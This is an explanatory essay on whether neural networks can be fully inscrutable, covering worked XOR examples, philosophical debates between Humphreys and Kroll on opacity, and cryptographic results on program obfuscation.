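# Whether Neural Networks Can Be Fully Inscrutable, and What Makes Them Black Boxes

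## What makes a neural network a black box

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a great many small, similar calculations. The first list might hold the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the second might hold scores for "cat" and "dog". The builders choose the program's general layout, but no programmer writes the rules for turning one list into the other. Instead, an automatic procedure called training adjusts the program's internal numbers until the outputs are right on a large set of examples. Image recognition, machine translation and chatbots all use neural networks.

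Anyone who has the file can read each of those internal numbers, but even the network's builders often cannot explain how it gets from a particular photograph to "cat". Engineers, journalists and lawyers therefore call neural networks black boxes. They use the phrase both when a company keeps the file private and when the file is public but nobody can make sense of it.

### A network small enough to check by hand

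The basic part of a network is the neuron, or unit. The name comes from a 1943 model of the nerve cell, though, as Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, point out, modern networks no longer draw on biology. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight for that input, adds up the products and then adds one more number, the bias:

z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b

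A fixed function then turns z into the neuron's output, called its activation. A very common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a bias of 0.5 and inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, z is 0.87, and so is the ReLU activation. In the simplest networks, neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

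A single neuron cannot compute even some simple functions. One example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that no single neuron can compute XOR if it answers 1 when z = w1x1 + w2x2 + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. With both inputs off, the answer must be 0, so b is at most zero. With either input on alone, the answer must be 1, so w1 + b and w2 + b are both above zero. Their sum, w1 + w2 + 2b, is therefore above zero. Since b is at most zero, w1 + w2 + b is also above zero, so the neuron wrongly answers 1 when both inputs are on.

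Two layers solve the problem. Jurafsky and Martin give this network:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

There are only four possible inputs, so it is easy to check them all.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This network has an explanation as well as a list of weights. The first hidden neuron counts how many inputs are on. The second stays at zero until both are on, and the output then subtracts it twice, which cancels the count of two. Someone who knows this can predict that changing the −2 to −1 would cancel only part of the count, so the last row would give 1 and the network would compute "at least one input is on" instead. Someone who had only the table of inputs and outputs could not predict this.

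The same function can also sit in a network that looks quite different. Swap the two hidden neurons, multiply everything going into one by 5 and into the other by 0.4, and correct for it on the way out:

h1 = ReLU(5·x1 + 5·x2 − 5)

h2 = ReLU(0.4·x1 + 0.4·x2)

output = 2.5·h2 − 0.4·h1

All four answers are the same as before, but the counting is harder to spot. There are infinitely many such variants. A program described in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) writes a network with several counters and a small state machine, then uses the same trick, shuffling and rescaling the neurons to keep the design from showing in the weights.

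### Training is simple, and the trained network is not

Textbook authors chose the weights above by hand. In practice training finds them. It starts from more or less random weights, runs an example through the network and measures how wrong the output is with a formula called the loss. Then, for every weight, it works out how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight were slightly larger. This slope is the gradient, and the standard method for getting all the slopes in one backward sweep through the layers is backpropagation. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

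new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

This is gradient descent. Suppose the weight that should be −2 in the small network is currently −1.5. With both inputs on, the output is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 instead of 0. If the loss is the squared error, it is 0.25, and its slope with respect to this weight is 1. A step size of 0.1 moves the weight to −1.6, and the loss drops to 0.16. Each further step closes a fifth of the remaining gap. The other three inputs have no effect on this weight, because h2 is zero for all of them. The weight moves towards −2 because the error is smallest there, and no part of the procedure refers to counting or cancelling.

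As the philosophers Duede and Davey (2024) stress in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, none of this is mysterious, and students in a first machine-learning course often have to write the backpropagation code themselves. The code is simple even for language models. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *microgpt*, fit the full method for training and running a small GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT, into 200 lines of plain Python. The comment at the top of the file, quoted in *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026), reads: "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency."

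In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but that training leaves it with millions of weights. Although researchers have every weight and can compute any activation, the two write that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they grasped how the network's processing works.

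Language models are much larger than the XOR network, which has nine numbers, counting its biases. Willison (2023), summarising a talk by Karpathy, notes that the 70-billion-weight version of the language model Llama takes up 140 gigabytes, at two bytes per weight. A person reading out one weight per second would need about 2,200 years to finish. Language models also use some operations that the XOR network lacks, but those are ordinary arithmetic too.

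The length of a neural network's computation is only part of the difficulty. Duede and Davey compare neural networks with the program that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used to prove the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map. That program checked 1,834 cases and ran for over a month, and no person can go through its working line by line. But Appel and Haken knew what it was doing at every moment, because it followed a method they had written down. If they had trained a neural network to judge the same cases, they could have said which case it was judging, but not how.

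The XOR network was easy to understand for several reasons that don't apply to large networks. It has only four possible inputs, so we can check them all, but a black-and-white picture of ten dots by ten has about 10^30 possible versions. Two ReLU neurons can be on or off in at most four combinations, while 300 of them allow more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most of these may never occur, but someone has to find out which do. Nobody has chosen what each neuron in a large network does, either. A network may even store more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping patterns, which researchers call superposition. Duede and Davey attribute the opacity to the combination of enormous size, nonlinearity (the bends that functions like ReLU introduce) and weights set by an error-driven, partly random process.

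### Black boxes and black-boxing

The term "black box" predates these systems. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, traces the problem to electrical engineering. An engineer is given a sealed box with terminals, may apply any voltage to the inputs and read anything at the outputs, and must deduce what he can about the contents. Sometimes the box was literal, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight had gone wrong and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether it was worth repairing.

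Ashby also imagines a box that has fallen from a flying saucer. The experimenter keeps a log of what he does and how the box responds. At 11.18, for example, he does nothing and the box hums, and at 11.19 he pushes a switch and the note goes up. Ashby concludes that everything the experimenter can ever learn about the box comes from rearranging that log, "all that, and nothing more". For the XOR network, the complete log is the four inputs with their four outputs. We can use it to predict every output perfectly, but not to distinguish the plain version of the network from the rescaled one. If Ashby's experimenter decides to record more variables, he has in effect a new box. So a system is a black box only to an observer who knows it solely by its inputs and outputs.

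The French sociologist Bruno Latour was interested instead in how people come to treat things as black boxes even when they could look inside. *Science in Action* (Latour, 1987) describes a programmer in Paris in 1985 who calls up a picture of the DNA double helix on his Eclipse computer. He takes for granted both the structure of the molecule and that the computer will run. But in 1951 Watson and Crick did not know whether DNA had two strands or three, and in 1980 the Eclipse was a tangle of cables that dozens of engineers could not keep working for more than a few seconds.

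Latour's later book *Pandora's Hope* (1999) defines black-boxing as the way technical work is "made invisible by its own success". When a machine runs well, people need to consider only its inputs and outputs. For example, people at a lecture hardly notice an overhead projector until it breaks down. When repairers arrive, people see it as a collection of lenses and bulbs, so black-boxing can be reversed, at least in this case.

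Latour's account partly applies to neural networks, since a firm whose network sorts its mail correctly has little reason to ask how it works. But the programmer in Paris had a user's manual and a biology textbook, and could have looked up either of his black boxes in an afternoon. Nobody has written an equivalent book for most large trained networks, and Latour's account leaves open whether anyone could.

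### What an observer can have

Arguments about opacity often go wrong because people mean different things by "access". At least four things need keeping apart.

Sending queries is the most limited kind of access to a network. A person using a chatbot through a website can only type something in and read the reply, like Ashby's engineer testing a sealed box, and can usually run only a limited number of tests.

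A second observer has the weights. She can run the network on her own machine, read any activation, and delete a neuron to see what changes. Anyone with enough hardware can do this if the network's weights are public.

The records of training consist of the code, the examples and their order, the settings, and the intermediate versions of the network. They show where the weights came from. Lillicrap and Kording think these records are more useful than the finished weights to anyone who wants to change the system or build another. To illustrate this, they ask the reader to imagine giving a trained image network to someone who has no idea how learning works. But they acknowledge that a person could look at every training image and still not grasp the whole set.

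The last is an explanation, an account of what the parts do that lets someone predict what would happen if those parts were different. "The second neuron cancels the count" is an example. An observer can have the queries, the weights and the records and still lack an explanation. An engineer who has read the explanation of the XOR network also understands it without ever running it.

How much an observer can learn from a network's weights also depends on the observer. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* reports that the AI model Astra passed all 478 tasks on networks whose weights a program had written, at every level of difficulty, even though some of those networks had been through the shuffling and rescaling that defeats a casual reader. On trained weights, its pass rate fell as the tasks got harder. But Astra also passed every task in which the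 weights alone determined the answer, so the drop doesn't prove that trained weights are illegible. Passing a task is still a weaker result than giving an explanation.

### Three proposed sources, and two questions

Writers on the subject give three main reasons why people lack an explanation of a neural network. The sociologist Jenna Burrell's well-known list is slightly different because it lists the public's lack of technical training separately.

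Secrecy and power can make a neural network a black box. A company or government agency has the weights and records, while other people can only query the network or see its decision. This opacity would shrink if the owner released the weights and records.

Another cause is avoidable design. The builders may have chosen a large network when a simple formula would have worked, trained it without considering whether anyone could understand the result, or thrown away the records. Access to the files would not help much here, but building the system differently would.

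The third is intrinsic complexity, which would remain in the trained network even after full disclosure and careful design. Lillicrap and Kording give a reason to expect some. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. No one knows a short set of rules for playing Go well. Knowledge of everyday objects seems even harder to summarize. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, clowns hold them, and a famous song has red ones, but no general principle yields these facts. If a network works because it has learned a great many such details, a short account of it may have to leave out much of what makes it work.

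One system can suffer from all three at once, and from outside they look much the same.

They also bear on two separate questions. The weaker is whether a given network is opaque to a given observer with limited time, tools and access. The stronger is whether a network could be fully inscrutable, so that no observer, with any tools or access, could ever learn how it works. A *Guardian* editorial of New Year's Day 2019, quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), came close to answering yes to the stronger question. It argued that investigators can in theory reconstruct each step that led to an air crash, and programmers can debug ordinary software in the same way, but neural networks "can't even in principle be debugged". But the computer scientist Joshua Kroll holds that no software is inscrutable in itself.

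In one sense the editorial was mistaken, since anyone with the weights and the input can replay every multiplication that led to a wrong answer. But people who ask why a network called a cat a dog want an explanation, not a replay of several billion multiplications, so the stronger question has to be about explanations. Failed attempts to explain a network cannot settle that question, because the next observer might have better tools, so settling it would take a proof. Lillicrap and Kording suggested that researchers might start looking for one, and also raised the possibility that some future machine could understand such networks even though humans cannot.

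## Arguments over whether any machine is inscrutable in itself

Before neural networks became common, philosophers were already arguing about computations nobody could follow. Scientists were drawing conclusions from computer simulations of weather and molecules that went through far more steps than a person could check. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher at the University of Virginia, wrote the definition of opacity that many later writers on neural networks borrowed, and he thought some computations are beyond what humans can know. Joshua Kroll thinks no computer system is wholly inscrutable, and that people who say otherwise misunderstand what kind of thing a computer system is.

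### Opaque to whom, and when

Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines two kinds of opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements". These are roughly the steps or parts that matter for knowing what the process does and whether to trust it. A process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of these elements.

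The rescaled XOR network is opaque to a student who has only its weights, until she works out that it counts its inputs. Nothing in her nature prevented her from understanding it. A language model with 70 billion weights is different, at least if every weight is a relevant element, because no human lives long enough to read them all.

The definition of essential opacity drops the time t but keeps X, the agent to whom a process is opaque. Calling a network fully inscrutable would require dropping X as well, which Humphreys never does. He argues that in some sciences machines now know more than people do, and he worries about how humans can judge methods that exceed their own abilities. He has little patience for arguments about what an ideal being could do. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, the critics he was answering, had imagined a future computer that could calculate every state of a system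 instantly. He calls this a "philosophical fantasy". Calculation time matters in practice, since a weather forecast has to be finished before the weather arrives.

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, takes Humphreys's "impossible" to mean impossible in practice, given the agent's limited time, money and computing power. On that reading, better tools for analysing networks would make fewer things impossible. But Humphreys's definition refers to the agent's nature, which a bigger budget does not change. On a stricter reading, where an agent's nature means things like human memory and lifespan, essential opacity would remain however large the budget. Humphreys remarks that humans cannot in principle see atoms. That is true on the stricter reading, but people have still learned a great deal about atoms by building instruments.

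Humphreys also describes one way opacity could end. Scientists run many simulations because nobody can solve the equations with pen and paper. If mathematicians invented a new class of functions that solved them, he writes, the opacity of the route from the model to its application would disappear. People would be no faster at arithmetic, but they could reach the same answers by a short route, without following the simulation's millions of steps. An explanation of a neural network would similarly have to give people a short route to the network's answers.

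Knowing every step a machine takes might not be enough to understand it. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. Its owner would have a mountain of computer tape, but she could not recognise turbulence or temperature in it without new concepts, which are not on the tape.

Beisbart (2021) objects in *Opacity thought through* that nobody can tell what the definition's "relevant elements" are. If they are large chunks of the computation, there are only a few, so a scientist can know them all and the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one matters. The same dilemma arises for a language model. Anyone can list its layers, which typically number in the dozens, but its multiplications are too many to list and mostly irrelevant. A person who asks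 why the model wrote a certain word wants parts of some middle size, like "the neuron that cancels the count", and no list of those comes with the weights.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek tried to fix the definition by calling a computation opaque if people cannot check by hand that it is correct. Beisbart grants that this is one thing people mean when they call simulations opaque, but thinks it is incomplete. It suits neural networks even less well, because their arithmetic can be free of mistakes and still not explain their outputs. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. On that account, a machine can be very opaque without being fully inscrutable.

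### Kroll's argument

Kroll had a different target in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018). Lawyers and critics of technology were describing some algorithms as black boxes by nature. Some concluded that nobody should use them for important decisions, and others that their harms were like pollution, a side effect that no one could foresee. Kroll thought both groups were letting the owners off too lightly. His argument goes roughly like this:

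1. People build every software system for some purpose, and they make choices and assumptions along the way.
2. Whoever puts a system into use has judged it fit for that purpose, and so has reasons for thinking it will do the job.
3. Other people can examine the design, the goals and those reasons. Kroll calls this intensional understanding.
4. They can also measure what goes in, what comes out and what happens as a result. He calls this extensional understanding.
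5. So people can understand any system in at least these ways, and no system is wholly inscrutable.
6. If somebody is still in the dark, the cause is the power that the system's controllers have over everyone else.

The terms "intensional" and "extensional" come from logic. An intensional definition of a collection gives a rule for membership, and an extensional definition lists the members. For the XOR network, the rule is "output 1 when exactly one input is on", and the list is the table of four inputs and their outputs.

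For an intensional understanding of a system, Kroll wants investigators to ask what it is for, who set its requirements, which alternatives the builders considered, why they rejected them, and how anybody knows that the finished system meets the requirements. In aviation and other safety-critical fields, engineers start from properties that must always hold. For example, a pilot's control must always move the matching surface on the aircraft, so the design needs several actuators in case one fails. The engineers then present the software with an assurance case, a document meant to persuade a sceptical expert that the software works as intended.

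Extensional understanding is more useful to outsiders, who rarely see design documents. They can audit a system from its results, as ProPublica did with the COMPAS risk score. Kroll accepts that an audit is never guaranteed to uncover a system's mechanism, but it can show when the system is doing harm.

Kroll calls the idea of a purely opaque system a category error, a mistake about what kind of thing something is. He argues that critics look inside a tool for reasons and values that belong to the people who designed, built and deployed it, and that investigators can question those people.

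Kroll applies the same thinking to complexity. Jenna Burrell had argued that the complexity of machine learning can make it opaque even without secrecy. Kroll replies in a footnote that "this, too, is a choice", since aviation has many complex systems with robust guarantees of safety or performance. The example is weaker than it looks. Engineers can give guarantees for an aircraft's control system because they designed it part by part, with a written job for each part, and so chose a kind of complexity they could keep track of. A team that trains a network chooses its size and its data, but not what each neuron will do.

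Kroll concedes that learning technologies are generally "difficult to understand at a mechanistic level", and that builders who simply apply them to data, without considering what the results should capture, create a barrier to understanding. But he calls the barrier illusory, because the builders chose it, perhaps out of laziness. He also accepts that mathematics limits what anyone can learn by analysing software, though he thinks designers can work around the limits. These passages are hard to reconcile with his abstract, which states that "the mechanisms of a system's operation can always be examined and explained". The builders' choice also doesn't make the barrier illusory, because they may be unable to undo it.

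### Does knowing the purpose explain the mechanism?

An auditor who knows the XOR network's purpose and has the full table of its inputs and outputs has complete extensional understanding of it. But she cannot work out from this information what would happen if someone changed a weight.

Kroll could reply that intensional understanding includes how the designers meant the system to work. That is fair for the textbook version, whose designers could have written "h2 cancels the count" in the documentation. But if gradient descent had found the same weights, the documentation would cover the layout, the examples, the loss and the reasons for choosing them. It would not mention a counter, because nobody would have decided to include one. Zednik likewise says that in machine learning generally, the developers do not wholly determine how a system solves its problem.

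One of Kroll's own examples has this difficulty. He imagines a lender's model that has learned to predict repayment from the quality of people's clothes, because well-dressed borrowers tend to have higher incomes. He argues that a proper review would reject the model, since nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. If clothing is a column in a spreadsheet, the reviewers will spot it. But if the model works from video interviews, they first have to discover that it is responding to clothes, which they can't learn from its purpose of predicting repayment or from its error rate.

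Anders Søgaard, a philosopher and computer scientist in Copenhagen, gives a similar example about a human in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024). A doctor called Mary has seen many patients with sleep apnoea, all of whom happened to have bushy eyebrows. Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, comes in complaining of shallow breathing at night, and Mary diagnoses sleep apnoea. Eric noticed her looking at his eyebrows and suspects that they determined her diagnosis. Mary's purpose is obvious and her record may be excellent, but Eric can't tell from either whether he is right. A tester could show her patients with thin eyebrows, but only after someone had thought that eyebrows might matter. Asking Mary may not help, because people are often wrong about their own reasons.

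Kroll writes that it may often be unnecessary to know the precise mechanism of an algorithm, just as we do not understand how humans make decisions. For a regulator deciding whether a lender can use a model, careful testing may well be more useful than a diagram of its neurons. But even if people don't need to know the mechanism, it does not follow that they could learn it if they wanted to, and only that second claim would count against full inscrutability.

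### Models without a full specification

Kroll's examples in 2018 were credit scoring, advertising and bail decisions, each of which has a purpose that can be stated in a sentence. Companies now sell language models that draft letters, fix code and answer medical questions, often to customers whose plans they do not know. The companies write rules for how a model should behave, but nobody can write down the right output for every request. "Fit for its purpose" then means something like having done well on the tests the developers thought of. The controllers still have reasons for releasing the model, as Kroll's second premise requires, but an outsider can learn much less about the model from those reasons than about a flight control from its specification.

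Some of the controllers also say they do not understand what they have built. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people outside the field are often surprised and alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work, and that this concern is justified. His main argument was that researchers could learn to interpret the models and should hurry, so he was not calling them inscrutable in principle.

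Amodei's statement is a problem for the last step of Kroll's argument, that inscrutability is "not a result of technical complexity but rather of power dynamics". Power can explain why a loan applicant knows nothing about the model that rejected her, but not why Anthropic does not understand Claude, because nobody is keeping the weights or the records from Anthropic. A company may find it convenient to call its product mysterious, and Kroll warns that calling a system's effects unforeseeable is a way of apologising in advance for its failures. But Lillicrap and Kording reported the same lack of understanding in 2019 about much smaller image networks, with no obvious failure to excuse.

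Kroll can reply with his argument that when a system causes bad outcomes, people should stop calling it inscrutable and instead call the use of inadequate technology malpractice by its controller. On this view, Amodei's statement is an admission of fault, because a company that cannot say why its model is fit for some use should not sell it for that use.

This is a reasonable view about blame, since a hospital should not escape responsibility for a machine by saying it never understood how the machine worked. But the accusation only makes sense if the company really does lack understanding, so the view assumes the opacity it was supposed to explain away. It also applies only to systems that somebody has deployed. A network that a student trained out of curiosity and never judged fit for any use would be exactly as hard to explain as the same network inside a product.

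The comparison with medicine doesn't settle the matter in Kroll's favour either. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without an agreed explanation of how it works. Prescribing it isn't malpractice, because trials show that it helps. Kroll admits that what counts as responsible enough behaviour with software is "almost entirely unexplored". If the standard resembles the one in medicine, a company could meet it with good tests and no explanation of how its software works.

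### Where the disagreement lies

Kroll's fifth step and Humphreys's claim are compatible. Kroll concludes that people can know something important about every system, and Humphreys claims that in some computations no human can know every step that matters. Both are true of Appel and Haken's program for the four colour theorem, since they knew its method but could not have checked all its working by hand. To find a real conflict, we have to specify more precisely what people don't know about a network.

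The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three levels of transparency, which *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) applies to neural networks. Algorithmic transparency means knowing the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs, such as "count, then cancel". Structural transparency means knowing how the code, or in a neural network the weights, carries out those rules. Run transparency means knowing what happened in a particular run of the program on a particular computer.

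A network's owner can have almost full run transparency because she can record every activation. Kroll defends this kind of transparency by pointing out that computers are deterministic, so builders can make any system reproducible if they make the effort. Duede argues that deep networks lack the other two kinds. He writes that we cannot know which algorithm a network follows because the algorithm developed autonomously during training. This is too quick, because even if nobody knows the algorithm when training ends, somebody may work it out later. Training could have produced the small XOR network, for example, and an engineer could then have found the counter in the weights.

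The philosopher Florian Boge draws another distinction, between how a network learns and what it learns. As Søgaard reports it, how-opacity concerns the way a network automatically changes its function in response to data, while what-opacity concerns the content it ends up with. A case that Duede describes shows that people can make progress on the "what" without understanding much of the "how". Mathematicians suspected that geometric and algebraic facts about knots were connected. They trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity called the signature from a list of geometric measurements, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for chance. They then calculated how sensitive its loss was to each measurement, and three stood out. The mathematicians now knew which inputs mattered, though not what the network did with them, and so they knew where to look for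 a theorem. The justification for their eventual result does not depend on the network.

Søgaard asks which properties of a network make it opaque, and he distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if human experts cannot say, on inspection, why it generally gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its training data led to its weights. He then tests five properties that writers have blamed for opacity by adding each one to a simple model that everyone agrees is transparent and asking whether the model becomes opaque.

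One of his transparent models is a decision tree, a set of nested if-then rules. His example puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class, and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other. This is XOR again, since an object belongs to the first class when exactly one of "red" and "box" is true of it. The tree is nonlinear, and anyone can understand it, so nonlinearity alone does not make a model opaque. Nor do two bends in a row. Søgaard gives these rules:

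f(x) = 3x + 4 if x is above 30, and otherwise x

g(x) = 4·f(x) + 3 if f(x) is above 15, and otherwise x

With a little patience, a reader can work out that the final result is x for values up to 15, 4x + 3 between 15 and 30, and 12x + 19 above 30. Nobody could keep track of thousands of such steps, but the difficulty would then come from the number of steps. Søgaard's verdicts on all five properties follow.

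| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size (very many weights) | Yes | No |
| Continuity (sliding numbers in place of symbols) | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality (inner parts with no assigned meaning) | No | No |
| Incrementality (training on small batches, one after another) | No | Yes, unless the order makes no difference |

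Søgaard answers "yes" for size because nobody could understand a decision tree with a million nested rules, even if each rule were clear. But some large networks are easy to explain. A network that adds up a billion inputs, each with a weight of 1, has a billion weights and a one-line explanation. Size is a barrier only when people cannot summarise the network, and researchers have to find out whether a given network has a good summary. Søgaard partly allows for this when he discusses remedies. He compares explaining a network to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*, where a shorter summary leaves out more or gets more wrong. Researchers can sometimes delete 19 out of every 20 weights with only a small drop in performance, but this still leaves 50,000 weights out of a million.

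He also offers what he calls a bold hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque, but he admits he has no proof that size is the only cause. A small network would refute the hypothesis if every attempt to explain it failed.

Training-opacity comes instead from missing records. Even a network with two weights is training-opaque if it learned from millions of examples in a random order that nobody recorded, because each weight may depend on that order. Kroll's point about choice fits this case well, since the builders could have stored the order and the intermediate versions but decided to discard them. It fits inference-opacity badly, because complete records do not make a billion weights any easier to summarise.

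Søgaard comes close to Humphreys on inference-opacity, arguing that a network's owner could print out the whole computation but no human being could take it in. He adds that human beings are more opaque in this respect, since no one can print out what went on in Mary's head. Schoeman (2025), in *Epistemic opacity*, extends the comparison with brains and suggests that opacity may be an emergent feature of a complex system rather than a defect. If so, neither power nor laziness would explain it. People struggle to understand brains and networks in a similar way, but that does not show that either is beyond all understanding.

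The two sides also tend to have different people in mind. Zednik argues that different agents need to know different things about a system, such as one a bank uses to assess the risk of a loan. A teller has to know what to type in and which number to pass on. An examiner has to establish whether the system obeys privacy and discrimination law. The engineers who maintain it have to find the weights, or the higher-level features, that lie between the input and the output. Kroll's design documents and audits would serve the examiner well but would do much less for an engineer who has to work out why the system misjudges one sort of applicant. Humphreys's worry is closer to the engineer's.

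Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, divide opacity into accidental and *per se*. Accidental opacity comes from avoidable things such as bad interfaces, missing documentation and institutional secrecy. In their hypothetical example, a welfare agency sends rejections without reasons, then fixes the problem by giving specific reasons and a way to appeal. *Per se* opacity is intrinsic to the complexity of certain models, especially deep networks. Their example is a system for reading chest X-rays that its own developers cannot interpret. They argue that organisations should reduce accidental opacity and manage *per se* opacity through oversight and a right to consult a human expert.

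The division accommodates both Kroll and Humphreys, but it leaves the boundary between the two kinds of opacity unclear. "Per se" means "in itself", yet Herrera and Calderón explain this kind of opacity by the limits of human interpretation, which makes it relative to humans, just like Humphreys's essential opacity. They also match accidental opacity with the opacity of training, which they attribute to Boge. That match can't hold in general, because better documentation would record the order of the examples, but gradient descent would still have made billions of small adjustments that no one can follow. The X-ray system counts as a *per se* case only because nobody has managed to interpret it yet, and a better tool might show that its opacity was accidental.

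### What would count as evidence against each side

Kroll's claim that no system is wholly inscrutable is very hard to refute. A counterexample would have to be a system in use whose controllers had no idea what it was for, had never tested it and could not observe its results. For the same reason, the claim adds little to an understanding of neural networks in particular.

Kroll's claim that opacity is a choice could more easily be wrong. A team might have every weight and record, document every decision, try hard to make its network readable, and still be unable to explain it. Kroll could answer that the team should have built something else, but that is a good answer only if there was something else to build. If researchers showed that a task has a readable solution that works about as well as the opaque one, Kroll would be right about that task. If they searched thoroughly and found none,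 the only choice left would be between an opaque system and no system, and it would be wrong to blame the opacity on power or laziness.

A definition cannot be false, but evidence could refute the further claim by Humphreys's followers that large neural networks are by nature opaque to humans. Refuting it would take an explanation that is short enough for a person to learn and correctly predicts the effects of altering the network's parts. If only another machine could hold the explanation, the network would still be opaque to humans by nature, but it would not be fully inscrutable, because one observer would have learned how it works.

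If good researchers with good tools keep failing to explain a network, that is some evidence that it is essentially opaque to people, but almost none that it is fully inscrutable. The closest thing to a proof of full inscrutability is a set of results from cryptography about programs whose workings are hidden, and even those apply only to observers with limited computing time.

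## What cryptography shows about hiding how a program works

Most cryptography hides data. Anyone may read the program that scrambles a message, and only the key, a short secret number, stays private. Program obfuscation, a smaller branch of cryptography, tries to rewrite a program's code so that it behaves as before but nobody can learn from the code how it works. Only obfuscation is relevant to whether a neural network could be inscrutable.

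### Hard to undo, easy to understand

The rule 3^x mod 17 raises 3 to the power x, divides by 17 and keeps the remainder. If x is 5, then 3^5 is 243, which is 14 × 17 + 5, so the answer is 5. Repeated squaring is a shortcut to the same answer. Squaring 3 gives 9, and squaring 9 gives 81, which leaves a remainder of 13. Multiplying 13 by 3 gives 39, which leaves a remainder of 5. This shortcut keeps the work manageable even when x has hundreds of digits.

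Finding x from the remainder is harder. As x goes up from 1, the remainders run 3, 9, 10, 13, 5, 15, 11, with no obvious pattern, so someone who knows only that the remainder is 5 has to search for x. If the prime is 17, she can try all sixteen powers. If it is a well-chosen prime of several hundred digits, no published method for ordinary computers would find x in a reasonable time. Cryptographers call a function that is easy to compute but hard to undo a one-way function. They believe such functions exist but have not proved it.

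The procedure is easy to understand. A reader who has followed it can predict what happens if the 3 is changed to a 2 (the answer for x = 5 becomes 15). By contrast, a program could add 1 to its input through ten thousand lines of tangled code. Anyone can reverse it by subtracting 1, but how the code produces its answer may be very hard to work out.

If a program uses a one-way function, someone can understand the program perfectly and still be unable to work out some fact about it. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when 3^x mod p is 5 and "no" otherwise, where x is the input and p is an enormous prime. An engineer could explain every part of the network without being able to find an input that produces a "yes".

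### The perfect black box

Theorems about obfuscation are mostly about circuits, which are programs made of logic gates that work on zeros and ones. They also apply to neural networks, because a neuron can do the job of a gate:

AND(x, y) = ReLU(x + y − 1)

NOT(x) = 1 − x

Every other gate is a combination of these two. An engineer can turn any program with fixed-length inputs and a limit on its running time into a circuit, and then replace each gate with a neuron or two. The network hides the program's workings as well as the circuit did, because anyone with the circuit could quickly have done the conversion herself, so she can't learn anything more from the network. If thoroughly obfuscated programs exist, then so do equally obscure networks, though an engineer would have built them rather than trained them.

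*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) gave the first theory of obfuscation, or hiding how a program works. An earlier version appeared in 2001. The paper's ideal is the virtual black box, an obfuscated program for which anything an efficient observer can work out from the code, she could also work out by sending the program queries. "Efficient" means that her computing time grows at most as a fixed power of the size of the problem. Even with every line of the code, she would be in the same position as Ashby's engineer with the sealed box.

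In symbols, write O(P) for the obfuscated version of a program P. For every efficient observer A who reads O(P), there has to be an efficient observer S who can only query P, such that

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S with queries to P = 1]| ≤ α

where α shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the program's size. The observers only have to answer a yes-or-no question about P. Asking for more would make the ideal impossible for a dull reason: someone with the code can always hand over a working copy of the program, and someone with only queries often can't.

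Even this modest version can't be achieved for all programs. The proof uses two programs, a lock and a checker. The lock contains two random strings of bits, a password and a reply. It outputs the reply when given the password and zeros for any other input. The checker takes another program as input, runs it on the password, and outputs 1 if that program returns the correct reply.

An observer who can only query the two programs will see only zeros from both. If the password has 128 bits, each guess has about one chance in 3.4 × 10^38 of being right, so she wouldn't notice if someone replaced the lock with a dummy that always outputs zeros. An observer with the code can give the lock's code to the checker, which outputs 1 for the real lock and almost certainly 0 for the dummy. Scrambling the code doesn't prevent this, because a scrambled lock still has to give the right reply to the password,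 and a scrambled checker still has to run the lock's code.

Barak and colleagues then join the two into a single program with a switch, which is enough for programs that accept inputs of any length. A circuit's input has a fixed size, and the obfuscated lock might be too big to fit, so they use a checker that lets the observer run the lock gate by gate on encrypted bits. The argument works because an observer who has a program's code can feed it to another program, which is impossible with a sealed box.

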